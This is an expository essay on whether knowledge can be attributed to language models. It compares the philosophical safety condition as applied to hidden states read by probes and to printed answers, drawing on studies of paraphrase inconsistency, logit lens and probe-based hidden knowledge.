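# Hidden-State Robustness and Output Robustness in Attributing Knowledge to Language Models

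## Safe knowledge, hidden states and answers that change with the wording

A language model's answer to a question can depend on how the user words it. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, but "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. The usual test for knowledge in the field checks whether a model fills in the blank correctly. This model passes with the first wording and fails with the second, so it is unclear whether it knows the capital of Germany.

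Researchers can also examine a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. A small classifier trained on these numbers can sometimes recover the right answer when the model prints a wrong one. Such cases bear on the safety condition in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge. Under this condition, a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. To apply it to a language model, a researcher has to decide whether to treat the hidden state or the printed answer as the belief.

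### The safety condition

Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and believes that it is noon. It is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. The belief is true and the person has a decent reason for it, yet it seems wrong to call it knowledge, because looking a few minutes earlier or later would have produced a false belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses this example, from Bertrand Russell, to introduce the safety condition.

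*Knowledge Under Threat* (Bogardus 2012) quotes the three best-known versions of safety. For Ernest Sosa (1999), a belief is safe if the person would not easily hold it without its being true. Timothy Williamson (2000) writes that someone who knows "could not easily have been wrong in a similar case". For Duncan Pritchard (2005), if a person knows something, her belief is true in nearly all nearby possible worlds (ways things might have gone) where she forms it in the same way. Sosa and Williamson allow no false belief in any close case, while Pritchard allows a few in the less close ones.

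Williamson gives no independent standard for how close a case must be to count as nearby. On his view, whether a case is similar enough depends partly on whether we would already say that the person knows, so nobody can use his version as a mechanical test. Pritchard does want an independent condition, but Leite (2006), in a review of Pritchard's book *Epistemic Luck*, objected that he never says clearly what "nearby" means. Anyone who tests a language model for safety therefore has to stipulate which cases count as nearby. Here, they are mostly rewordings of the same question.

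Safety is also relative to the method the person used to form the belief. Robert Nozick introduced this restriction for a rival condition, and Piller (2017) explains in *Beware of Safety* that the defenders of safety adopted it. In Nozick's example, a grandmother sees her grandson and so believes that he is well. Had he been ill, the family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine. She would then have formed a false belief from what she was told, and that error does not count against what she knows by looking.

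*There Cannot Be Lucky Knowledge* (Pritchard, 2013) describes a person who settles sums by flipping a coin and so comes to believe that 2+2=4. This belief is true in every possible world, but it is unsafe because the coin could just as easily have led the person to believe that 2+2=5. The test for safety therefore covers whatever beliefs the method would have produced in nearby cases, including beliefs in other propositions. Any test on reworded questions needs this broader scope, because rewording a question about Germany's capital can't change which city is the capital, only whether the method produces the answer Berlin or Hamburg.

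Whether an answer counts as safe then depends largely on how broadly one describes the method. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts a coarse description, such as "vision", with a fine one, such as vision of large objects at close range in good light. A model's method can likewise be described as "answering questions about capitals" or "completing this exact sentence". On the finer description, the Hamburg completion comes from a different method and is excluded from the comparison, which would make safety very easy to achieve.

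Closeness also differs from probability. Pritchard imagines two people who each hold a losing ticket in a billion-to-one lottery. One concludes from the odds that she has lost, and the other reads the result in a reliable newspaper. A misprint is more likely than a win, yet intuitively only the newspaper reader knows that the ticket lost. According to Pritchard, this is because the first belief would have been false if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a misprint requires a series of mishaps. Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, likewise describes safety as modal rather than probabilistic. So if a model answers 95 of 100 rewordings correctly, we can't tell whether it meets the safety condition without knowing how close the other five are.

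Some philosophers deny that knowledge has to be safe, and Sosa himself came to agree. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, recounts Sosa's counterexample, in which a person looks at a red surface in white light, but a prankster might as easily have shown them a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks the person plausibly knows that the surface is red. Bogardus rejects three earlier counterexamples because the believer was in danger only just before forming the belief, and then offers his own. Piller argues instead that inquirers want to be able to reach the right answer, whatever it is, and he sees no epistemic interest in whether one particular belief would have stayed true.

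Even its defenders think safety is only part of knowledge. Pritchard describes a helpful demon who arranges the world to fit a person's coin-flip guesses about the colour of people's socks, so the guesses are always true but are not knowledge. These disputes matter less for language models than they may seem to. A reader who relies on a model's answer has reason to care whether it could easily have been wrong, however "knowledge" is defined. Piller's preferred notion, being safe from error on the questions one asks, is close to what tests with reworded questions measure.

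### From a question to an answer

A model first splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions, so the last vector comes to carry information about the whole question. The hidden state is the vector at a given layer and token position.

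An output layer turns the last layer's hidden state into a score for each token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks a token, either by a weighted random draw or by taking the highest score, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. The model's assertion is this answer as a reader would understand it.

Picking a single token discards information. Suppose the output layer gives Berlin a score of 14.2 and Hamburg 13.9 under one wording, but gives Berlin 13.9 and Hamburg 14.1 under another. The answer margin, the difference between the scores of two competing answers, goes from +0.3 to −0.2, and this small change makes the assertion wrong instead of right.

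A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from hidden states, for example whether an answer is correct. To build one, a researcher collects answers whose correctness she can check, runs each through the model with its question, and saves the hidden state at one layer and position together with a label, correct or incorrect. The simplest probe computes a score *w·h + b*, where *h* is the hidden state, *w* holds one weight for each number in it and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts *w* and *b*, but not the model itself, until correct answers tend to score high and incorrect ones low. The researcher then tests the probe on answers kept out of training. If the data include rewordings of a question, all its versions should go in the training set or all in the test set, since otherwise the probe may succeed by recognising the question.

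Researchers often report the result as an AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one. If three correct items score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the correct item scores higher in five of the six pairs (0.4 loses to 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUC measures only the ranking, a probe with a high AUC can still misclassify many items if the researcher sets the cut-off between "correct" and "incorrect" badly.

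A probe's high AUC on fresh items means that the information is decodable, meaning that some readout can recover it from the hidden state. A readout is any procedure that turns a hidden state into an answer, such as a probe or the model's own final layers. A high AUC does not establish whether the model itself uses the information the probe finds, and researchers disagree about this.

### How often the answer changes

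A paraphrase flip occurs when rewording a question without changing its meaning changes a model's answer from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. Benchmark averages are a poor guide to how common flips are, because an average can stay the same while individual answers change, if gains and losses cancel. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. They tested 34 models on these, keeping the answer options in their original order and taking the highest-probability token as the answer. The models' scores fell significantly, while their ranking stayed relatively stable.

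In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined individual answers from 13 models to free-form questions. The questions came from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, which test facts, and GSM8K and MATH-500, which test mathematics. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded paraphrases that shared too many words with the original, that a judge model rated as asking for something different, or that failed an automatic check that the two versions implied each other. Human annotators then checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed that both questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of them. The models ran without random sampling, so random token choice cannot explain the differences in their answers.

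Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points. The table gives two less reassuring figures for four of the models. The first, before the slash, is the mismatch rate, which is the percentage of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the majority result across wordings. The second is the percentage of questions on which at least two wordings gave conflicting results.

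| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.9 / 29.7 | 9.1 / 21.0 | 3.1 / 15.1 | 4.9 / 7.7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 15.0 / 35.5 | 13.7 / 25.8 | 4.1 / 16.5 | 6.2 / 12.3 |
| Llama-3 8B | 15.7 / 32.9 | 17.2 / 36.4 | 13.7 / 34.0 | 12.1 / 24.3 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 21.8 / 47.2 | 23.1 / 39.2 | 11.4 / 31.7 | 11.9 / 21.5 |

Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9 percent on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and by majority vote, but the two results differed on 23.1 percent of the questions.

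These inconsistency rates include more than flips between correct and incorrect answers. On the two factual benchmarks, graders labelled answers correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a model that answers one wording wrongly and declines to answer another also counts as inconsistent. Qwen-3 1.7B got only about one percent of SimpleQA right under any wording, so its 47.2 percent inconsistency must be mostly switches between wrong answers and no answer. GPT-4.1 got 38.3 percent right, so far more of its inconsistency could be flips between correct and incorrect answers, but the table does not report these separately.

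Faghih and colleagues also counted the questions that a model answered correctly under every wording and those that it answered correctly under at least one. The every-wording count is the closest these studies come to testing assertions for safety. The at-least-one count is much higher, in some cases 30 percentage points above ordinary accuracy, and the researchers take the surplus as a sign of knowledge that the model has but fails to retrieve. Some of the surplus may instead be luck. A model that guessed afresh between two options under each of six wordings would be right at least once 98 percent of the time. Lucky guesses are less likely when the answer is a name or a date, but they are still possible.

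An experiment in the same study does not settle the question. The researchers had seven models paraphrase each SimpleQA question before answering it, and six of them then gave more correct answers. For several of those six, wrong answers increased much more than correct ones. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2 to 12.3 percent correct and from 39.5 to 68.2 percent incorrect, which looks more like the result of attempting more questions than of better recall. GPT-4.1 is a clearer case of better recall, because its correct answers rose by 2.4 percentage points with almost no increase in wrong ones.

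Across six sizes of Qwen-3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more consistent. Consistency also rose when the models reasoned at length before answering, though considerable instability remained.

Models make more errors when the rewordings are chosen to mislead them. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write paraphrases, rewarding it when a paraphrase kept the meaning but made another model answer wrongly. They tested each target model only on questions it had first answered correctly. GPT-5 failed on a single rewording in 4.5 to 9.9 percent of cases and on at least one of five in 11.9 to 26.0 percent, depending on the benchmark and the size of the paraphrasing model. DeepSeek-R1 failed on a single rewording in 20.8 to 49.8 percent of cases and on at least one of five in 33.5 to 65.4 percent.

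These rates do not measure how often models fail in everyday use, since ordinary users do not search for the phrasing most likely to cause failure. The same judge checked whether paraphrases kept their meaning and gave the rewards in training, so the paraphrasing model may have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is another reason for caution. Still, safety depends on what could easily have happened, so a natural-sounding rewording that makes the model fail is relevant even if few people would type it. GPT-5 is the newest model in the three studies, and its successors may answer more consistently.

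### Five definitions of knowledge

Does a model know the answer to a question if its answer changes with the wording? Fierro and colleagues took five definitions of knowledge from philosophy, restated each for language models, and asked 105 people to rate their agreement with each definition on a scale from 1 to 5. About half of the respondents were philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. In the table, "agree" means a 4 or 5 and "disagree" means a 1 or 2.

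| Definition | When a model knows a proposition p | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | p is true, and the model believes p and all that follows from it, and nothing that conflicts with it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| Justified true belief | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a rationale for p | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| Knowledge as a basic notion | p is in the model's store of knowledge | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
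| Intellectual virtue | p is true, the model believes p, and only an aim at truth causes the belief | 62% agree | 57% agree |
| Predictive success | the model probably knows, in the true-belief sense, both p and the relevant things that follow from it | 60% disagree | 36% disagree, 31% agree |

Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not lay eggs. These answers conflict, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals on the true-belief definition. When asked to explain step by step, it gave a sound rationale, which is enough for justified true belief. It also meets the definition based on predictive success, because "mammals do not lay eggs" holds most of the time.

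Among the philosophers surveyed, 54 percent said language models don't know anything now and 11 percent said they do. Among the computer scientists, 31 percent said they don't and 34 percent said they do. More respondents thought models could know things in theory, including 24 percent of the philosophers and 55 percent of the computer scientists. The ratings of the definitions are rougher evidence, because the survey left out the requirement that a believer accept everything that follows from a belief, and its wording of predictive success included "useful", which the researchers suspect misled some people.

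The five definitions concern what the model believes in the actual case, what supports the belief and what follows from it. None is a safety condition, because none covers what the model would have believed had things gone slightly differently. They do overlap somewhat with safety. A model that accepts a sentence but rejects a rewording of it already fails the true-belief definition, because the rewording follows from the original. The virtue definition, like safety, is meant to exclude truths that someone reaches by accident. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model should have to get every paraphrase right before anyone says that it knows the fact. Under the common test, one wording that works is enough.

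Their definition of belief as high confidence in p compared with its rivals also does not specify where to measure that confidence. Suppose a probe recovers Berlin from the hidden state under both wordings, but the model prints Berlin under one and Hamburg under the other. The model passes on this pair of cases if safety requires what the hidden state encodes to be right in nearby cases (representation safety), but fails if safety requires the output to be right (assertion safety).

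## Two versions of the safety condition, stated exactly

A test of either version has to cover other answers that the method could easily have produced, as with the coin-flipper who believes that 2+2=4. But it can't cover every possible error, because a person could nearly always have been wrong about something, as Zhao points out in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety*. *Global Safety* (Hirvelä 2019) proposes the narrower requirement that the person could not easily have reached a false belief in the same inquiry.

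For a language model, the inquiry is the question, and the beliefs to check are the answers the model could have given. The rewordings must therefore be versions of the same question. Zhao discusses a case in which soccer fans reliably know who won, lost or tied but are often wrong about scores. Defenders of safety could reply that a false belief about the score does not count against the belief that a game was a tie, because "What was the exact score?" is a different question.

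### The definitions

Let p be the true answer to a question, and Q a set of n nearby wordings of that question, including the one the user typed. For each wording q, the model computes a hidden state h(q) at a chosen layer and word position, and makes an assertion a(q). A readout r turns the hidden state into an answer, r(h(q)).

| | Strict form | Graded form |
|---|---|---|
| Representation safety | r(h(q)) = p for every q in Q | the share of wordings in Q for which r(h(q)) = p |
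| Assertion safety | a(q) = p for every q in Q | the share of wordings in Q for which a(q) = p |

The strict form follows Sosa and Williamson. The graded form is easy to measure but does not quite match Pritchard's view, which allows errors only in the less close cases. To test for Pritchard's condition, a researcher would have to divide Q into close wordings, for example those that differ from the original by a word or two, and freer ones. A model that answers 18 of 20 wordings correctly could then pass if both errors were on freer wordings, but would fail if either were on a close one.

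The definitions need an adjustment for models that decline to answer. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who sees a car coming can safely believe that it is coming, even if she might easily have looked at a squirrel instead and formed no belief about the car. By the same reasoning, a wording that the model doesn't answer should drop out of Q and not count as an error. A model that answered only two wordings out of twenty could then count as safe, so the number of answers matters too. Many probes cannot decline, because they always pick one of the candidates. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models predict the results of short programs, used a probe with an extra option for hidden states from which it could recover no single-digit answer.

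Graded assertion safety also differs from paraphrase consistency, which *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) defines as the share of rewordings that produce the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is true. A model that wrongly answers Hamburg to all five wordings of a question scores 1 for consistency and 0 for graded assertion safety.

### Why neither version implies the other

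The output layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state, so the answer margin between Berlin and Hamburg is also a weighted sum of those numbers. A simple probe's score is too, but it can use different weights from the margin.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the last hidden state has only two entries and is (2, 1) under wording A and (2, −1) under wording B. For both the probe and the output layer, a positive result means Berlin and a negative result means Hamburg. A probe with weights (1, 0) gives 2 under both wordings, so representation safety holds. If the output layer's weights for Berlin over Hamburg are (1, 3), the answer margin is 2 + 3 = 5 under wording A and 2 − 3 = −1 under wording B, so assertion safety fails. If the two sets of weights are exchanged, assertion safety holds because the model answers Berlin both times, but representation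 safety fails because the probe gives Hamburg under wording B.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026), in *RepProbe*, found a gap of this kind in models that take video as input. They asked the models how many times an action repeats in clips with 1 to 20 repetitions. For the strongest models, they also trained a linear probe on the final-layer state that the output layer takes as input. The probe's counts were substantially more accurate than the models' answers, which clustered on a few numbers. Khoshnoodi and Bargal do not take the probe's accuracy as evidence that the models can count.

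For any one wording, there are four possibilities: the state and the answer are both right, only the state is right, only the answer is right, or both are wrong.

### Ten apples, five wordings

All four combinations occur in a small experiment in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026). The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how many apples there are. Llama-3.2-3B, a small 28-layer model from Meta, answered 14. Venkatesh then tried four other wordings of the instruction. The model always output its highest-scoring token, so the differences between its answers are not due to random sampling.

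| Wording of the instruction | State entering layer 26 | Answer | Which is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Count the number of times…" (original) | 10 | 14 | state only |
| "How many times does the word…" | 10 | 10 | both |
| The list first, then the question | 8 | 8 | neither |
| "Tally the occurrences…" | 8 | 10 | answer only |
| "Count 'apple' in…" | 8 | 8 | neither |

Both strict conditions fail, and both graded scores are 2 out of 5. The state is right for the original and "how many" wordings, and the answer is right for the "how many" and "tally" wordings. They share one wording here, but the same scores could occur with none or two shared, so a researcher has to report the joint results as well as the averages.

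Venkatesh read the state with a logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state from an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. He applied it at the last token of the prompt and recorded which whole number from 1 to 19 scored highest. The "state" column in the table therefore shows the highest-scoring number at a single layer, as read by this one method.

The result depends heavily on the choice of that layer. Under the original wording, the leading number is 8 entering layer 22, 14 entering layer 24, 10 entering layers 25 and 26, and 14 again after layer 26. If Venkatesh had read the state just after layer 26, only the "how many" wording would have had a correct state. The representation-safety score would have been 1 out of 5, and the original wording would have moved from "state only" to "neither".

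A reading of 10 also may not show that the state encodes the count. Under the original wording, the lens applied to the state entering layer 26 gives 10 for lists of ten, eleven and twelve apples, and it gives 6 for a list of seven and 8 for a list of nine. Like the time on Russell's stopped clock, the reading is right for ten apples but would have been the same for eleven.

Other evidence suggests that the state does carry information about the count. Venkatesh trained a linear probe at each layer on lists of 3 to 15 repeated words. At layer 26, its R² was 0.95, so its predictions accounted for 95 percent of the variation in the true counts. For lists of these lengths, the typical error is then about 0.8, and rounding the prediction to a whole number would often give the wrong count. In the early and middle layers, R² was above 0.99, for a typical error below 0.4. The probe results are therefore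 better evidence of an accurate count in those layers than of an exact count at layer 26. Venkatesh reports only lens readings for the five wordings, so we don't know whether a probe would have found 10 under all of them.

Venkatesh claims more broadly that the models represent the count correctly and that a specific block then overwrites it. He tested five small models and found that three failed to count ten apples, each giving a fixed wrong number. He traced each error to a feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each word position separately) about 85 to 93 percent of the way through the model. To test this explanation in Llama-3.2-3B, he replaced the layer-26 block's output with its average output on lists of different words. The model then answered 11 for ten apples, 11 for eleven and 13 for twelve. Without the replacement, its state after that layer had pointed to 14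 in all three cases. So the block contributes to the error, but removing its effect does not reliably restore the right count. In Llama-3.2-1B, switching off the corresponding block never produced the right answer.

The five wordings complicate the explanation further. The lens gives 10 as the leading number entering layer 26 under both the original and "how many" wordings, but the block changes it to 14 only under the original. The difference must therefore come from something else in the vector or from other word positions.

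The "tally" wording, where only the answer is right, resembles a case that Zhao uses against broader versions of safety. Roger's friend wrongly believes that British intelligence keeps brains in vats and, to hide this, tells Roger that it does not. Roger believes this, and it is true. The technology does not exist, so his belief could not easily have been false, and his friend is reliable on every other topic. Zhao argues that Roger still lacks knowledge, since he is right only because his friend's lie cancels out his friend's mistake. A model whose later layers turned a wrong count into the right one under every wording would satisfy assertion safety in a similar way. It is unclear whether that happened here, since the lens may have missed a correct count in the state.

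The experiment shows that the four combinations can occur, but it covers only one model, one list length and five wordings, so it doesn't show how common they are. The scores depend on what counts as nearby. When Venkatesh separated the apples with commas, line breaks or vertical bars, Llama-3.2-3B answered 10 each time. Adding one version with each separator to Q would raise the score for assertion safety from 2 out of 5 to 5 out of 8.

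### Choosing a layer

Representation safety requires choices that assertion safety does not, such as which layer to probe. The table gives invented values for the probe's Berlin score minus its Hamburg score, so a positive number means the probe picks Berlin.

| Layer (invented numbers) | Wording A | Wording B | Wording C | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.3 | 2/3 |
| 20 | +1.1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | 3/3 |
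| 30 | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.2 | 1/3 |

The state satisfies the strict condition at layer 20 and fails it at the other two layers. Real models can differ this much between layers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) tested counting in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. In early layers, a linear readout rounded to a whole number matched the true count 69 to 96 percent of the time. By the last layer, its accuracy had fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points.

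If a researcher picks the layer after seeing the results, the state will look safer than it is. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, trained probes on medical exam questions and answers in textbook prose, then tested them on versions in three other styles: a patient's words, a clinical note and casual internet language. For their main result, they picked the best layer separately for each style. The average drop in AUC from textbook prose to the other styles ranged from 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the rule for choosing the layer. A fairer test of safety would choose the layer using other questions before trying any of the wordings in Q.

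### Choosing a readout

A readout that returned Berlin for every hidden state would pass on every wording of the question about Germany. So besides giving the right answer throughout Q, the readout has to work on questions with other answers, and the researcher has to fix it before testing. The assertion needs a similar check, since a model that answered Berlin to every question about capitals would also pass on the question about Germany.

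Even readouts that pass such checks can disagree. In the invented two-number example, a probe with weights (1, 0) gives Berlin under both wordings, but a probe with weights (1, 3) gives Hamburg under wording B. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) isolates this effect directly by holding a hidden state fixed and decoding it with the output layer from a different point in the model's training. Any difference in the result must come from the readout.

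A probe's weights depend on its training examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives an extreme example in which the prescribed answer is true when the model deals with an ally and false when it deals with a rival. On the ally examples, "true" and "prescribed" are the same label, so a probe trained only on those examples cannot distinguish the two. On final-layer states from rival examples, this probe had an AUC of 0.006, ranking them almost exactly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of example had an AUC of 1.000. A researcher would conclude that the state is nearly always wrong if they used the ally-trained probe, and always right if they used the other.

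The rest of the model can also serve as the readout. Chen and colleagues took the hidden state at the end of a prompt containing a short program, inserted it into a prompt without the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. They compared this answer with that of a linear probe on the same hidden state. In their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first found the right answer an average of 10.7 layers before both methods agreed on it, counting only the cases where they eventually agreed.

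The programs came in pairs that performed the same calculation, one as a loop and the other with each step written out. The probe first recovered the answer at about the same depth for both forms. But when the steps were written out, the model more often failed to put the answer into a form its remaining layers could decode. A pair like this could satisfy representation safety when the readout is the probe and fail it when the readout is the remaining layers.

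### Ranking or threshold

"Correct" can mean that the readout scores the right answer above all others, or that the right answer's score passes a threshold. These invented scores show the difference, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Wording (invented numbers) | Berlin | Hamburg | Berlin ranks first | Berlin passes 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 | yes | no |
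| C | 0.70 | 0.85 | no | yes |

If Q contains only A and B, the state is safe by ranking but not by threshold. If it contains only A and C, the reverse is true.

In the medical study, rankings held up better than thresholds. The average AUC was 0.775 on textbook prose and fell by about 0.10 in the other styles. But for one of the four models, the best threshold varied from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the style. A fixed threshold could still be right most of the time, because moving the threshold changes little if most scores lie near 0 or 1. On textbook prose, using the best threshold instead of 0.5 raised average accuracy only from 70 to 73 percent. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) found a similar problem with probes that predict whether a text contains the evidence to answer a question. Even when a probe ranked the versions of a given scenario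 well, a threshold did not necessarily work on new scenarios.

Ranking is the better choice for a comparison with assertion safety, because a model that always outputs its highest-scoring token also uses a ranking. It will answer Berlin even if Berlin leads by very little. The probe and the model should also choose from the same candidates, since choosing between Berlin and Hamburg is easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues gave both of their readouts the same options for this reason. A threshold makes more sense for tasks such as flagging false statements one at a time, when there is no rival answer to compare.

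### Moving without changing the answer

Rewording a question usually changes the hidden state, but representation safety requires only that the readout stay correct. The size of the change therefore does not by itself measure safety. If a rewording adds a vector *d* to the hidden state, the score of a linear probe with weights *w* changes by *w·d*, so even a large change at right angles to *w* leaves the score the same.

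The invented probe again has weights (1, 0). If the state moves from (2, 1) to (2, 41), a distance of 40, the score stays at 2. If it moves from (0.1, 1) to (−0.1, 1), a distance of only 0.2, the answer changes from Berlin to Hamburg. Under the same readout, identical states must give the same answer, but closeness doesn't guarantee this.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested Qwen2-7B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, putting each answer in five forms, such as with "To be precise" in front. In the directions that best separate correct from incorrect answers, the variance between correct and incorrect answers was about 17 times the variance between forms of the same answer. This is evidence that the encoded correctness survives small changes in how an answer begins, though the experiment did not reword the questions. The ratio is also an average, so some answers may still cross the boundary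 between correct and incorrect.

Rewording can also shift several states together. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that a concept's representation changes with the context, while the relations among its representations in different contexts stay consistent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a probe scores Berlin at 2 and Hamburg at −1 under one wording, and that another wording lowers both scores by 3. Berlin, now at −1, still ranks above Hamburg, at −4, but no longer passes a threshold of 0. Refitting the probe for the new wording would correct for the shift. Without refitting, the state would appear to have stopped encoding the right answer. Shifts like this could explain why rankings held up better than thresholds in the medical study, although Mishra and colleagues did not test that explanation.

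## Correct answers that can be read inside a model that answers wrongly

Rankings also let researchers compare a model's hidden states with its outputs on one scale. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) ranked candidate answers and found that all three models they tested encoded more facts than their output probabilities revealed. Researchers later traced correct answers through the last stages of the computation to find where they disappear. In one tightly controlled case, the scores from which the model chose its wrong answers still contained most of the information about the correct ones.

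### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues take a question with several plausible answers, some correct and some incorrect, and score each answer by some method. They then pair each correct answer with each incorrect one. For a single wording q of the question, K_q is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. K is the average of K_q over all wordings. K\* is 1 if the correct answer scores higher in every pair under every wording, and 0 otherwise. If a question has two wordings, and a method ranks all pairs correctly under one and half of them under the other, K is 0.75 and K\* is 0.

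A model's K for a given fact depends on the scoring method. "External" methods use only the model's output probabilities. Gekhman and colleagues tested three: the probability of generating the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability that the model outputs "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Their "internal" method was a linear probe. They define hidden knowledge as a higher average K for an internal method than for every external one.

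With a probe as the scoring method, K\* is close to strict representation safety by ranking, but slightly more demanding because every correct version of the answer must score higher than every wrong answer. The probe reads the hidden state that the model computes from the question and a candidate answer together. It therefore tests whether the right answer, once supplied, can be identified as right from that state, which may be easier than producing the answer from the question alone.

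Gekhman and colleagues asked who a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician and who wrote a book. They chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess. They put about 1,700 questions to each of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 1,000 answers per question. Another model graded the answers. For 64 percent of questions, the samples didn't include the reference answer, so the researchers added it by hand.

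The probe had the highest average K in all 12 combinations of model and relation. On average, it beat the best external method by 40 percent in relative terms, as in a rise from 0.50 to 0.70. The advantage was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. P(True) was the best external method in every case. Llama's gap is small largely because P(True) worked well for it, since Llama could confirm, when asked, much of what it failed to generate.

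Gekhman and colleagues give the example of Gemma's scores for the question "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Candidate answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Adjusted for length | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
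| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo Buses | yes | about 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| BMW engines | no | about 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | 0.041 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Only the probe ranks both correct answers above all four wrong ones. The ranking is less secure than its perfect score suggests, because "Volvo" beats "BMW Group" by only 0.015. All six probe scores are below 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject both correct answers.

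Gemma never generated "Volvo Buses" in its 1,000 samples. For 56 percent of all questions, none of a model's 1,000 samples was correct. In 9 percent of questions, the model never generated the reference answer, yet the probe scored it above every wrong candidate. The figure is 7.2 percent when counting only questions where no other version of the right answer appeared and the model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.

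A bias towards likely answers can't explain why the probe ranked the reference answers first in these cases, because the models were extremely unlikely to give those answers. The probe could have learned such a bias from its training data, in which the correct examples were the models' own top answers and the incorrect examples were sampled at a setting that makes unusual outputs more common.

The probe also improved the models' answers, though not by much. Taking the most probable token at each step answered 21.2 percent of questions correctly on average. Choosing the sample that the probe scored highest out of the 1,000 raised this to 23.7 percent, an average relative gain of 12 percent. When the reference answers were added to the candidates, the figure was 32.0 percent, a relative gain of about 52 percent over the first method. This last method is unusable in practice because it requires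 already having the right answer, but it shows how often the samples lacked an answer that the probe would have chosen.

The definition of K covers all paraphrases of a question, but the experiment used only one wording for each, because sampling and marking 1,000 answers is expensive. With one wording, K is the same as K_q, and K\* shows only that the ranking was perfect for that wording. The probe might rank Volvo Buses first for "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" and BMW first for "Who makes the Volvo B58?", and the experiment would not have detected it. The experiment is evidence of a gap between hidden states and outputs, but it did not test how robust either is to rewording.

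### Similar gaps in other tasks

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers per question. This improved accuracy most when the model showed no preference for the right answer across its samples, by 30 to 40 percentage points for some types of error. However, probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely did better than scores computed from the model's output probabilities. A probe that works only on the kind of question it was trained on may have learned something about that dataset rather than a general sign of correctness.

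Arithmetic allows a cleaner test because nobody has to judge whether an answer is correct. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums of three-digit numbers and trained probes on the hidden state at the equals sign. They balanced their 800 sums so that the model got half wrong. Probes predicted the first digit of the true sum more than 90 percent of the time. If the test items were split the same way, a probe with that accuracy must have been correct on at least 80 percent of the sums the model got wrong, even if it was perfect on the rest.

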